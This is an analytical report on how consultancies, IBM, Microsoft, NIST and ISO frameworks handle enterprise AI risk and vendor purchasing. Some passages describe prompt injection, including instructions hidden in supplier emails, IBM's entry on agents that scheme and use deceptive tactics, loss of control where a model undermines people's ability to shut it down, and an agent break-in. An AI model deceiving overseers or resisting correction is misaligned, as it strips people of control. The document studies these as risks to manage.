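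In the latest case, on July 29, 2026, The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) described errors in PwC reports meant to win consulting work in the Middle East. The reports contained made-up sources and false footnotes, including a web address that ended in "chatgpt.com", according to Constantin's *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (2026).

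### What the errors are evidence of

The firms already knew about this risk. KPMG's guide to trustworthy AI includes checks for invented content, and all four firms' frameworks include reliability as a principle. But either staff did not follow the firms' rules on checking AI output, or those rules did not cover these publications, and the firms have not published enough detail to show which.

One person could have checked KPMG's 45 references in seven and a half hours, at ten minutes each. Outsiders could also find the errors unusually easily, because anyone can search for a book or a court judgment. Most failures of corporate AI are harder to see. For example, a job applicant wrongly rejected by a company's AI has no public source to check the decision against.

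These cases are therefore good evidence that firms do not always follow the frameworks they publish. They cannot show how often the firms fail, because nobody has counted the reports they publish or the errors their reviewers catch beforehand. GPTZero also used an automated search to look for bad citations, so it was bound to find the worst examples.

The cases provide much less evidence about whether the frameworks choose the right risks. If anything, they support the consultancies' emphasis on accuracy, since invented facts are a common and harmful problem. But a firm could check every footnote and still have a framework that leaves out weapons and loss of control, while a firm with careless marketing staff might have chosen its list of risks well.

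They also don't directly measure the quality of the firms' assurance work, which different staff carry out under stricter rules. A June 2025 warning from the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's accounting regulator, is more relevant to that work. It said that the Big Four were failing to monitor how AI and automated tools affected the quality of their audits, as Paoli noted in his article on the Australian report. Before paying a firm to check AI systems, a company might reasonably ask how the firm checks the AI it uses itself.

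### Where independence rules apply

Critics of AI assurance also worry that the firms have conflicts of interest. *Big Four weighing up new AI audit offerings* (2025) notes that the firms have been criticised in the past for selling both accounting and advice to the same clients, and that they have many partnerships with suppliers of AI tools.

A consultancy that assesses a company's AI can have two separate conflicts of interest. A firm that installed the pharmacy chain's chatbot and then provided assurance on it would be judging its own work, and a bad report might lead the client to ask for its money back. A firm that had never worked for the pharmacy chain could still have an interest in the model behind the chatbot. KPMG, for example, uses Claude in its own client platform, so if it found Claude unreliable at another company, the finding would reflect badly on its own product.

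The accounting firms can reply that their profession has long dealt with conflicts of interest, and they have a good case, at least for formal assurance. Anyone who gives assurance under ISAE 3000 must meet ethical requirements, including having no conflicts of interest. EY recommends choosing assessors who are accountable under published standards such as the international code of ethics for accountants. Much of Britain's AI assurance comes from developers that assess their own models, and they are hardly more independent than the accounting firms.

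Much of the work in this market falls outside that reply.

| Work | Do accountants' assurance rules apply? |
|---|---|
| An accounting firm gives assurance under ISAE 3000 | Yes, including the requirement on conflicts of interest |
| An accounting firm installs AI or advises on its risks | Not to that work itself, though it could create a conflict if the firm later gave assurance on the same system |
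| An accounting firm sells an "assessment" that is not a formal assurance engagement | Not the assurance standard, even if the client calls the result an audit |
| A technology consultancy or start-up sells "AI assurance" | Not automatically, so the buyer has to ask which standards it follows |
| A company's internal auditors check its AI | They may follow different standards, and they work for the company they are checking |

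Alliances are harder to judge than self-review. EY's paper says there should be no conflicts of interest but does not discuss whether an alliance with the laboratory behind a client's model counts as one. Here the client is the pharmacy chain, and the alliance is with its supplier. The conflict would be much more obvious if the firm were auditing the laboratory itself, because its client would also be its business partner.

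A buyer can hire one firm to install a system and another to assure it, but it is harder to avoid an assurer that does business with the model's developer. Deloitte, KPMG and PwC all have deals for Claude, so if a company's chatbot runs on Claude, at least three of the Big Four do business with the model's developer. The company could hire a smaller firm, or ask the assurer to disclose its agreements with the developer and what it earns from them.

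## Vendor risk lists from IBM and Microsoft

A company can also manage its AI risks with software, but the software reflects its vendor's view of which risks matter. IBM's governance product, watsonx.governance, has a built-in list of risks called the AI Risk Atlas. When staff propose a new use of AI, they fill in a questionnaire, and their answers determine which risks on the list the company reviews. Microsoft publishes the rules it applies to its own work, in one document for its products and another for its most capable models.

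### What the Atlas contains

*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) explains that IBM wanted a shared vocabulary for AI risks and a way to work out which ones matter for a particular use. The paper's July 2025 version sorts 95 risks into five categories.

| Category | Risks | Where the risk comes from | Example for the pharmacy chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 16 | The data that developers use to train or adjust a model | The data includes patients' records |
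| Inference | 18 | Mainly what people put into the model while it runs | A visitor types instructions meant to trick the chatbot |
| Output | 21 | What the model produces and how people use it | The chatbot invents a refund rule |
| Non-technical | 18 | Law, governance and effects on society | Nobody knows who is responsible for the chatbot |
| Agentic | 22 | AI that takes actions | An agent orders the wrong medicine |

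The March version of the paper did not have the agentic category, which is now the largest. Each entry has a short definition and a reason for concern, and some have an example from the press. IBM's *AI risk atlas*, the version for customers, also tags each risk as old, made worse by generative AI, or new. It tags data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, as old and hallucination as new.

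The entries are much more specific than the consultancies' principles, but they overlap with one another. If the pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, one employee might record it as "hallucination", another as "incomplete advice" and a third as "harmful output".

### How the list becomes a questionnaire

IBM's watsonx.governance has three questionnaires, according to Cassagnol and Hind in *IBM enhances the capabilities of watsonx.governance with the new Model Risk Evaluation Engine*. The first covers the proposed use, regardless of the model, and can identify risks such as prompt injection. The second covers the model and can identify biased training data. The third covers the model and use together and can identify hallucination, which matters more in some uses than in others.

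According to IBM's instructions, the software then uses the answers to identify potential risks, and the people responsible for those risks assess them one by one. The proposal can move to the next stage once they have approved every risk or marked it "Not applicable". Other departments then review it.

Heather Gentile, who directs product management for watsonx.governance, says in IBM's *Expanding on ethical considerations of foundation models* that the resulting risk profile becomes part of the model's audit trail. The profile is useful to an auditor as a record of what staff decided, but it doesn't establish whether they were right.

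### Prompt injection, from definition to action

*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn an Atlas entry into a set of questions. Its prototype has the same three-part structure as IBM's product. The paper applies the prototype to a chatbot at a tourist attraction, but the steps would be the same for the pharmacy chain.

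1. *Definition.* In a prompt injection attack, someone manipulates the text that a model receives to make it produce unexpected output.
2. *Condition.* A panel of five AI risk researchers decided when a company should consider the risk. Their condition was that a malicious user can send the model a prompt.
3. *Questions.* The researchers turned the condition into three questions. Will the input include content from people? Could the users include malicious people outside the company? Could those people send inputs and see the outputs?
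4. *Flag.* The pharmacy's chatbot is on a public website, so the answer to each question is yes, and prompt injection becomes a "potential risk".
5. *Review.* Someone reads the pharmacy's description of the chatbot's purpose and users, and decides whether the risk is relevant.
6. *Action.* IBM's open-source software, Risk Atlas Nexus, links risks to detectors and recommended actions. For prompt injection, the pharmacy could run IBM's Granite Guardian alongside the chatbot to detect attacks. The software also has recommended actions from NIST's framework, which are mostly changes to a company's processes.

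IBM's product adds tests and a self-assessment. Its evaluation engine calculates risk scores for different models, so the pharmacy could compare them before choosing one. Staff then estimate the risk before controls ("inherent" risk) and after them ("residual" risk). Suppose the inherent risk is 20 successful prompt injections a month. If a detector stops 90% of them, the residual risk is two a month.

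A detector's score on a standard test might not predict how well it works on the pharmacy's website. The Atlas lists this problem too, as "unrepresentative risk testing".

The questions can also miss a risk. Suppose the pharmacy has a second assistant that reads emails from suppliers and is used only by employees. Staff could reasonably answer that it has no malicious users outside the company, so the prototype would not flag prompt injection. But an outsider could hide instructions in an email. The Atlas covers this under another entry, "indirect instructions attack", which would need its own questions.

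Writing good questions for the whole Atlas would be a lot of work. The panel needed 14 conditions for five risks, and at that rate, all 95 risks would need 266.

### Weapons misuse and loss of control

The Atlas covers weapons misuse under a broader entry, "dangerous use", the risk that people use generative AI "with the sole intention of harming people". IBM's *Dangerous use risk for AI* gives biological attacks and cyberattacks as examples.

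The entry says that a model with this potential needs careful evaluation and governance, but not how much help with a weapon would be too much. A model that helps someone write a threatening letter and one that helps a novice make a virus could both fall under it. The laboratories set thresholds to separate such cases. IBM also attributes the danger to harmful information in the training data, whereas the laboratories test how much a model would help an attacker.

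Loss of control has no entry of its own either. The closest entry is "misaligned actions", in which an AI agent acts against human values, guidelines or policies. IBM's *Misaligned actions risk for AI* lists several ways this can happen. For example, an agent may apply its goals wrongly in a new situation, or develop a capacity for scheming and then use "deceptive tactics". This is close to what the laboratories mean by misalignment, but the entry does not mention agents that resist correction or shutdown.

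The same entry also covers agents that choose tools in a biased way and people who use an agent for unintended purposes. A company could restrict the agent's tools, write an acceptable-use policy and consider the entry dealt with, without checking for deception.

Another entry, "AI agents' impact on human agency", is about people thinking and deciding less for themselves. It sounds closer to loss of control because it describes control shifting from humans to machines, but it is a different problem from an AI system defeating people's attempts to stop it.

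IBM's marketing gives little attention to dangerous use and misaligned actions. Cassagnol and Hind give ten examples of risks the questionnaires can identify, and neither of these is among them. They use "rogue" to describe a chatbot that gives customers incorrect or harmful guidance, and they stress the damage to the company's reputation.

### What two lists lose in translation

Bagehorn and colleagues put several risk lists into a common format and linked their entries, so someone who looks up a risk in one list can find related risks in the others. This helps a company that already sorts its risks by NIST's categories and would not want to start again with IBM's.

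The links are not always between equivalent risks. Bagehorn and colleagues show that the Atlas's page on hallucination, where a model produces false statements, names two related risks. One is NIST's "confabulation", a near-synonym. The other is "overreliance", where people trust a model too much, from a list by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The page puts both under "Related Risks" without showing that confabulation is much closer to hallucination.

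If the pharmacy trains its staff to check the chatbot's answers and marks overreliance as dealt with, a compliance officer who follows the link might conclude that hallucination is under control too. But the chatbot would invent as many doses as before, and customers, who had no training, would still read them. The Atlas's separate entry for "over- or under-reliance" would have been a closer match.

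Translating one list's categories into another's can also remove detail. If a company files another list's entry for biological weapons under IBM's "dangerous use", someone reading the company's records couldn't tell that the concern was weapons.

Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Risk Atlas Nexus* that differences between lists can complicate analysis. Their software comes with nine lists and reduces the problem by showing a risk's original definition next to related risks, controls and tests. In their example, a user describes a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms. A language model picks out potential risks, such as confabulation and data privacy, and the user reviews them. The user chooses which list the model works from, so two people who describe the same chatbot could see different risks.

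### Whether customers add their own risks

Both the product and the open-source software let customers add risks, which IBM's researchers call "bring your own risks". A hospital could add an entry for a model that gives unsafe advice about a rare disease, and the pharmacy could add one for biological weapons.

IBM's papers and product pages give no figure for how many customers do this. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report over 5,700 visits to their online demonstration, positive informal feedback and strong customer interest in using the library within an IBM product. But some of those visitors may have used only the lists that IBM supplies.

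The open-source software also makes those lists the easiest choice. According to IBM's *Risk identification*, a guide for developers, the software uses the supplied lists unless the developer specifies a folder of custom ones. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* shows it loading 556 risks by default in November 2025. That is too many to consider for every chatbot, so the risks a company considers depend largely on how the software and its users shorten the list.

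### Microsoft's two frameworks

Microsoft separates risks that depend on how people use AI from those that come from a model's abilities. Its Responsible AI Standard sets requirements for its own product teams on matters such as fairness, privacy, reliability and safety. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers threats to national security and large-scale threats to public safety. Microsoft's submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes these as risks that "warrant additional governance steps".

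| | Responsible AI Standard | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Unfair or unreliable products, and failures of privacy and security | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| What triggers it | A team develops an AI product | A model falls under frontier AI laws, or Microsoft substantially retrains a model |
| Intended readers | Microsoft's product teams | Microsoft's model developers and executives, as well as regulators and the public |

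Under the frontier framework, Microsoft first tests a model's general skills, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. It repeats these tests at several stages of training and at least every six months. If a model does well enough to suggest dangerous abilities, specialists examine it more closely and rate each risk low, medium, high or critical. For example, a model is high-risk if it gives meaningful help to someone with a scientific or technical education who wants to make and use a known biological weapon.

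Microsoft can release a low-risk or medium-risk model under its ordinary responsible AI rules. If a model's risk is high or critical, Microsoft must reduce it to medium or below before release, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot. This promise is firmer than Anthropic's current one, though Microsoft's own executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

Microsoft is more explicit than IBM about loss of control, which it defines as a model undermining human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Microsoft added this risk and harmful manipulation in February 2026, in an update that followed the EU's Code of Practice and new laws in California and New York. But it has not set thresholds for either risk and says it is still researching how to test for them, so it is not yet clear what test result would stop a release.

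The pharmacy chain would not fill in either document, but the Standard affects how Microsoft designs the products the chain buys. Under the frontier framework, Microsoft gives customers documentation that includes a summary of the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risks. Microsoft also promises to publish each model's risk rating.

The documentation gives customers more to do about ordinary risks than about catastrophic ones. Microsoft expects companies that build a model into their own systems to check for problems such as bias, which depend on local laws and customs. They receive the weapons rating as a finished result. This division of work is sensible, but a purchasing department with no decision to make about the rating might never read it.

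Buyers may also misjudge which models the frontier framework covers. It applies to models that Microsoft develops, and to outside models only if Microsoft retrains them with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A customer that uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud service, as Deloitte's Australian firm did, would normally need to read OpenAI's safety reports as well as Microsoft's.

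Shared tests could make vendors easier to compare. SecurityBrief US reports that Microsoft is helping the industry group MLCommons expand its AILuminate tests to areas such as jailbreak resistance, performance in different languages and psychological harm from chatbots. These tests would help the pharmacy choose a chatbot, though they seem to match the Standard more closely than the frontier framework.

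### What a default list does to attention

A company that starts from a vendor's list may stop looking for risks once it has dealt with every risk on the list. IBM's approval process makes this easy, because only unresolved risks on the list hold up a proposal.

The questions also leave out some risks on the list. Piorkowski and colleagues excluded effects on jobs, communities and the environment because these do not belong to any one part of an AI system, such as its data or its prompt. They warn that companies need to consider such risks in some other way, though a busy company might not do so.

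The main principle of the IBM and Microsoft lists is that a model's use should decide which risks matter. This is sensible for hallucination, which is a serious problem in a legal summary but may be harmless in a brainstorming session. It works badly for weapons, because a pharmacy that considers only how it uses its chatbot has no reason to check whether the chatbot could help someone make a dangerous virus.

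The reply to this criticism is that many companies would otherwise have no list at all. Piorkowski and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone in an organisation knows every AI risk in detail, and they see no obvious way to identify one list as universally correct. The survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey supports the reply, since few organisations in it considered national security relevant. A risk officer without a list would probably write down wrong answers and data leaks but not think of weapons, whereas the Atlas would at least show them the term "dangerous use".

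This is a good argument for having a default list, but it does not justify everything IBM included or left out. It is also hard to tell how much a default list narrows or widens the range of risks teams consider, because IBM's papers do not compare companies that use the Atlas with companies that write their own lists. A simple experiment would give the Atlas to half of a company's project teams and a blank page to the rest, then compare which serious risks each group missed.

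If most customers do keep the defaults, IBM could achieve a lot by adding one question about whether the model's developer has tested if it can help someone make a biological weapon, and where the results are. Piorkowski and colleagues would already flag toxic output as a potential risk when a model's documentation doesn't state whether the developer screened the training data for toxic content, because there is no evidence to the contrary. Under the same rule, if a laboratory published nothing about weapons tests, every customer would have a risk to resolve before using its model.

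## How NIST and ISO standards enter corporate purchasing

A buyer can write its own list of risks or ask its suppliers to follow a public document. Most enterprise frameworks borrow from two such documents, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. A supplier can pay for an audit against ISO/IEC 42001 and show customers the certificate, but there is no certification for NIST's framework.

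A hypothetical example shows how both documents affect a purchase. A bank wants an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts and drafts replies to complaints. It plans to buy the assistant from a software vendor, which rents the underlying model from a frontier AI laboratory.

### The four functions and the meaning of "safe"

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the management of AI risk into four functions:

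- *Govern*: the bank decides who is responsible for the assistant, how much risk it will accept, and what it will do if the vendor's system fails.
- *Map*: staff describe the assistant's purpose, its users, its outside components and the people it could harm. They then make a first decision about whether to go ahead.
- *Measure*: staff test for the risks they have mapped, both before launch and regularly afterwards.
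- *Manage*: staff decide which risks to deal with first, reduce them, and plan how to respond if something goes wrong.

The functions contain 72 numbered outcomes, such as having a contingency plan for failures in high-risk AI from other companies. NIST says that organisations may choose which outcomes to apply and that the framework is not a checklist. A vendor that tells the bank it is "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" might have applied all 72 outcomes or only a few.

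NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) takes its definition of "safe" from an ISO technical specification. The framework defines a safe AI system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. EY's definition is almost the same but leaves out property, and both apply only under "defined conditions".

NIST also describes how a company should show that a system is safe. The remaining risk must not exceed the company's risk tolerance, which NIST does not prescribe, and the system must fail safely, particularly when working beyond the limits of its knowledge. The tests cover only the safety risks that staff identified when mapping, so if the bank never considered weapons, it would have no reason to test for them.

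NIST asks for broader mapping than most buyers probably do, including effects on society and the planet and uses beyond the intended one. It also says that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until people can manage them. This is firmer than anything in the Big Four's definitions of safety, but it appears in the opening discussion of priorities rather than among the 72 outcomes, which a purchasing department would be most likely to copy into a questionnaire.

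### Twelve risks of generative AI

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists twelve risks. A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology, as Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* explains.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or design help for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
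| Confabulation | False statements that a model presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Energy and other resources that models consume |
| Harmful bias and homogenization | Discrimination, and outputs that become too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | People trusting a system too much or becoming emotionally attached to it |
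| Information integrity | False or misleading content spread on a large scale |
| Information security | Help for cyberattackers, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works or trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Includes synthetic images of child sexual abuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from other companies that nobody has properly checked |

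The profile lists risks alphabetically, which is why weapons come first. A bank that used it would find two of the laboratories' main concerns, weapons and cyberattacks, but not loss of control. The closest entry to that, human-AI configuration, is mostly about how people behave around AI.

NIST limited the profile to risks it thought were supported by evidence in 2024, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That was reasonable for a document meant for ordinary companies, but it has become harder to defend since the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The profile also cites research in which language models gave little more help with biological attacks than a search engine. A risk officer who reads it today could easily assume that finding is current.

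NIST covered misuse in more detail in a separate draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The draft sets out seven objectives, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how a company manages it, and includes appendices on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. It is mainly for developers, who know most about a model's design and abilities.

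The draft gives deployers a smaller role. They can start from the developer's information about misuse, then focus on safeguards before launch and monitoring afterwards. The bank could therefore ask its vendor for the laboratory's test results, restrict the assistant to logged-in customers, and watch for strange requests. The institute also notes that a model is only part of the danger, since an attacker usually needs materials and equipment too. A purchasing team that used only the main framework might never read this draft.

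NIST is now revising the framework, according to a notice on its website, which still offers version 1.0. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing the first two would affect risks in the profile, and removing the third would affect outcomes in the framework that call for diverse teams. None of the three topics concerns weapons or loss of control.

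In related work outside the framework, NIST published a report in November 2026 on an AI incident workshop that more than 400 people had attended. The report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies have used for all AI since an executive order in September. The responsibilities of developers, deployers and users after an incident still need to be clarified, so for now the bank would have to settle them in its contract.

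### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. To meet the standard, a vendor must decide which activities the management system covers, assess their risks, and assess how its AI could affect people and society. It must then choose controls, train staff, audit its own work and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the vendor must justify leaving any out.

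A certifier first reviews the vendor's documents, then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The certificate shows that an independent organisation found a working management system within the stated scope.

Suppose the vendor's tests show that the assistant gives the wrong overdraft fee in 2% of answers. The vendor should have recorded that figure, considered who might lose money, decided whether 2% was acceptable and made someone responsible for the problem, and the auditor can check all of this. But the standard sets no maximum error rate, so a vendor that had carefully justified a 10% error rate could be certified too.

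The bank also needs to read the certificate's scope, because the vendor could have certified its recruitment software and not the banking assistant. Even if the scope includes the assistant, the certificate covers how the vendor manages its AI, including its suppliers, and is not a test of the laboratory's model. If the laboratory had its own certificate, the bank would know that the laboratory had a process for deciding which risks to accept, but not whether the model could help someone make a virus.

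Certifying the management system instead of the model makes sense because laboratories release new models every few months. A certificate for one version would soon be out of date, whereas a company with a working system should test each new version. This argument is convincing for wrong fees, which the vendor can measure and customers will complain about, but less so for catastrophic risks, which may produce no complaints until something goes badly wrong. For those risks, the bank would need to know what the laboratory tested and what it found.

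### How Microsoft checks its suppliers

Microsoft applies these ideas as a buyer as well as a seller. Its Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance (SSPA) programme covers suppliers worldwide that handle personal or confidential data, or use AI systems, in their work for the company. New suppliers cannot start work until they have completed the programme's checks, according to Microsoft's *SSPA* page.

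Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), the twelfth version, sets out how a supplier of AI gets approval.

1. The supplier fills in a profile. It declares whether it is a "publisher", which develops or controls an AI system, or a "deployer", which installs or runs one.
2. It has 90 days to answer Microsoft's requirements and sign a statement that it complies.
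3. It provides independent assurance on the AI requirements. It can either hire an assessor to check them or submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.
4. Microsoft gives it a status of Green or Red. Microsoft's purchasing software checks that the status is Green before a deal can go ahead.

The certificate is therefore optional, which is a recent change. The eleventh version of Microsoft's *SSPA Program Guide* required it for "Sensitive Use" AI, such as systems for credit scoring or medical diagnosis. The twelfth dropped that rule but extended the AI section, which had applied only to publishers, to deployers too. A vendor that builds a product on another company's model would need independent assurance to sell it to Microsoft.

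Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) lists the titles of the AI section's 13 requirements, which include prohibited practices, risk assessment, transparency, monitoring, incident reporting and "Failure of Intended Use". No title mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although a supplier could consider all three under risk assessment.

Microsoft's guide lists large language models and general-purpose models as examples of what a publisher might supply. Under its frontier framework, Microsoft rates its own powerful models for weapons risk before release, but none of the 13 titles requires a similar rating from an outside supplier. Microsoft's business groups can add their own requirements, so the company may ask for such a rating in another way.

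Microsoft also limits the assessor's job to checking whether a supplier's answers are accurate, and tells assessors not to decide which requirements apply. If the assessor finds an unmet requirement, the supplier has to fix it before submitting the assessor's letter. Microsoft can ask to see the assessor's test records, but the supplier chooses and pays the assessor.

Microsoft has also become less demanding about testing. In *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates*, Sefchick (2026) explains that the company cut its requirements from 67 to 63, adding one on prohibited AI practices and removing one on red teaming. The red-teaming requirement was probably the closest of the AI requirements to how frontier laboratories look for dangerous behaviour. A supplier can now apparently reach Green without anyone having red-teamed its AI.

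### Questionnaires and contract clauses

Few buyers have Microsoft's resources, so many send suppliers a standard questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud services, has one for AI. It turns the 243 controls in the group's AI Controls Matrix into questions. Suppliers can publish their answers in a public registry and send customers a link instead of answering the same questions for each one.

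A supplier can reach the registry's first level by assessing itself, while the second combines the published answers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Om_Vaiti (2025), writing for Microsoft, announced that Microsoft 365 was among the first products to reach the second level. Publishing the answers is useful because a competitor or researcher can notice a false one. But the matrix is based mostly on threats to the supplier or its customers, such as data poisoning, model theft, leaks and service failures.

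Larger purchases usually involve a tender, in which the buyer publishes its requirements and invites suppliers to bid. The buyer can either exclude suppliers that lack a certificate or award points to those that have one.

Once the bank has chosen a vendor, it can put its expectations in the contract. Some clauses would be much more useful than others.

| Clause | If the vendor breaks it | Weakness |
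|---|---|---|
| Keep an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The bank can leave if the certificate lapses | The assistant could get worse while the certificate stays valid |
| Follow the NIST framework | The bank would struggle to prove a breach | NIST lets each company choose which outcomes to apply |
| Report AI incidents within 72 hours | The bank can claim for losses caused by a late report | Much depends on how the contract defines "incident" |
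| Send the laboratory's latest risk report before changing the model | The bank can refuse the change | It works only if the laboratory publishes such a report |

Only the last clause deals with the model's abilities. A vendor might resist it, because keeping that promise would depend on the laboratory. The vendor could more easily promise to pass on whatever the laboratory publishes, and to say so when the laboratory has published nothing.

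### A bank scores two vendors

The bank's regulator may influence what the bank asks its vendors. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework for examining how banks use AI. The OCC (2026) tells examiners to give more weight to the consequences of a failure than to the sophistication of the technology. In its example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework places checks on vendors under "Assurance", along with testing and internal audit.

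Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the OCC's framework creates no new expectations for banks. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. That is sensible for most failures, since a wrong payment harms a customer whether a person or a program made it. But a bank that ranks AI tools by the consequences of how it uses them will probably treat a drafting tool as low risk, even if the underlying model is highly capable.

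Suppose the bank gives each vendor a score from 0 to 10 on five criteria. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

S = Σ (weight × score)

The weights add up to 1. The bank has included safeguards against weapons misuse because a board member asked about them, but has given them no weight.

| Criterion | Weight | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.3 | 9 | 8 |
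| Security | 0.3 | 8 | 8 |
| AI governance | 0.2 | 9 | 7 |
| Price | 0.2 | 7 | 8 |
| Safeguards against weapons misuse | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| **Total** | **1** | **8.3** | **7.8** |

Vendor A wins with a total of 2.7 + 2.4 + 1.8 + 1.4 = 8.3, against Vendor B's 2.4 + 2.4 + 1.4 + 1.6 = 7.8. It would also win if its weapons score were 0 and Vendor B's were 10, because weapons have a weight of zero. The board member would see weapons on the scoresheet and might assume that the weapons score had affected the decision.

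A certificate, by contrast, could change the result. Suppose the bank awards three of the ten governance points for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and only Vendor A has it. If Vendor B also got certified, its governance score would rise from 7 to 10 and its total from 7.8 to 8.4, so it would win without changing its assistant.

The bank could give weapons safeguards a weight and reduce the other weights in proportion. Vendor A would still win at a 5% weight, by about 7.99 to 7.86, but Vendor B would take the lead at just under 7% and would win by 7.92 to 7.67 at 10%. Vendor A could then win the contract back without improving its poor safeguards. If it cut its price enough to raise its price score from 7 to 9, its total would be 8.03.

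A pass-or-fail condition prevents that trade. The bank could require every vendor to supply the laboratory's results from tests for weapons misuse and a description of its safeguards. If Vendor A could not supply them, the bank would exclude it, whatever its total. The choice of condition matters, because making the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate compulsory instead would have excluded Vendor B, which has the better safeguards.

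Both vendors might also rent the same laboratory's model and use the same safeguards. They would then get the same weapons score, and giving that score more weight would not separate them. A pass-or-fail condition could still exclude them both. The bank would have to wait, find a vendor that uses another model, or drop the condition. The condition would put more pressure on laboratories if many large buyers adopted it together, because a single bank might well drop it.

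### Whether purchasing follows the frameworks

Microsoft's guide is good evidence that a standard can affect who gets a contract, because the company has written its rules down and its software enforces them. But Microsoft is only one buyer, and an unusual one, since it also develops AI and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. techUK has reported more generally that purchasing teams are starting to make AI governance a contractual obligation, though it did not measure how many.

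Counts of certificates would show only how many suppliers have bought one, and a supplier might do so to satisfy a customer, prepare for a law or improve its marketing. The number of certifiers is a similarly indirect sign. In July, O'Bannon (2026) reported in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* that Aprio, another accounting firm, had entered the market. Aprio presumably expects suppliers to pay for certificates, but that does not show whether buyers read them.

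Surveys give more direct evidence of buyers' views, though they rarely ask about specific purchases. In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, about a third of organisations named each document as an influence on their decisions about responsible AI. Those decisions could have concerned training courses or internal policies rather than purchases. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) presents EY's AI Risk and Governance Survey, published in September 2026, as a source of insights on governance, AI agents, cybersecurity and closing a "confidence gap". EY sells services that could help close such a gap. Executives' confidence in their governance also would not show which supplier they chose or why.

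Pollock and Williams's academic study of Gartner's rankings offers a better method. A similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 would follow a tender from the first draft to the signed contract and record when someone added the standard, who asked for it and whether it excluded any bidders.

A buyer's use of a standard doesn't show whether the standard changed what the buyer wanted or only described what it already wanted. Microsoft's history shows some of both. The company already accepted security and privacy certificates as proof that suppliers met its rules. When it added AI to the rules for its 2025 financial year, it wrote 18 requirements of its own and linked them to ISO/IEC 42001, according to Schellman's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements*. It now accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates because the standard closely matches its requirements. That suggests Microsoft already wanted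 to check its suppliers' AI, and the standard gave it a convenient form of proof.

The rule on sensitive uses, by contrast, created demand for the certificate itself. A supplier of credit scoring software, for example, needed the certificate even if an assessor had approved everything else. Microsoft has now dropped the rule. If many of the suppliers it covered let their certificates lapse, the rule was probably the main reason they had them, while any that renew must have other reasons.

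Researchers could run a broader test by comparing the questions in banks' tender documents from before December 2023, when ISO/IEC 42001 was published, with those banks ask now. Banks would almost certainly have asked about data leaks without the standard, but a question about a product's effects on society, which the standard requires suppliers to assess, would more likely be new. If so, frameworks influence buyers most on subjects that buyers would not have thought of themselves. For most banks, these include weapons misuse and loss of control, so leaving them out of a standard matters more than leaving out data leaks.

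### A certificate and a famous name

Accountants have warned against relying too heavily on standards. *Assuring AI foundation models* (2025), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), reports on a panel the institute held. Franki Hackett, who leads work on audit data and ethics at the accounting firm Grant Thornton, said a company may believe "they're all good" because it follows ISO 27001, an information security standard, and buys from Microsoft. She said what matters is how the company uses the model in its own environment.

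Her warning also applies to ISO/IEC 42001. The bank might choose a certified vendor and a model from a famous laboratory, then connect the assistant to every customer's records without restricting what it can read. Neither the certificate nor the laboratory's reputation would prevent the assistant from leaking those records. Hackett also said that with so many voluntary frameworks now available, it is hard not to cherry-pick, and that an easy framework may have blind spots.

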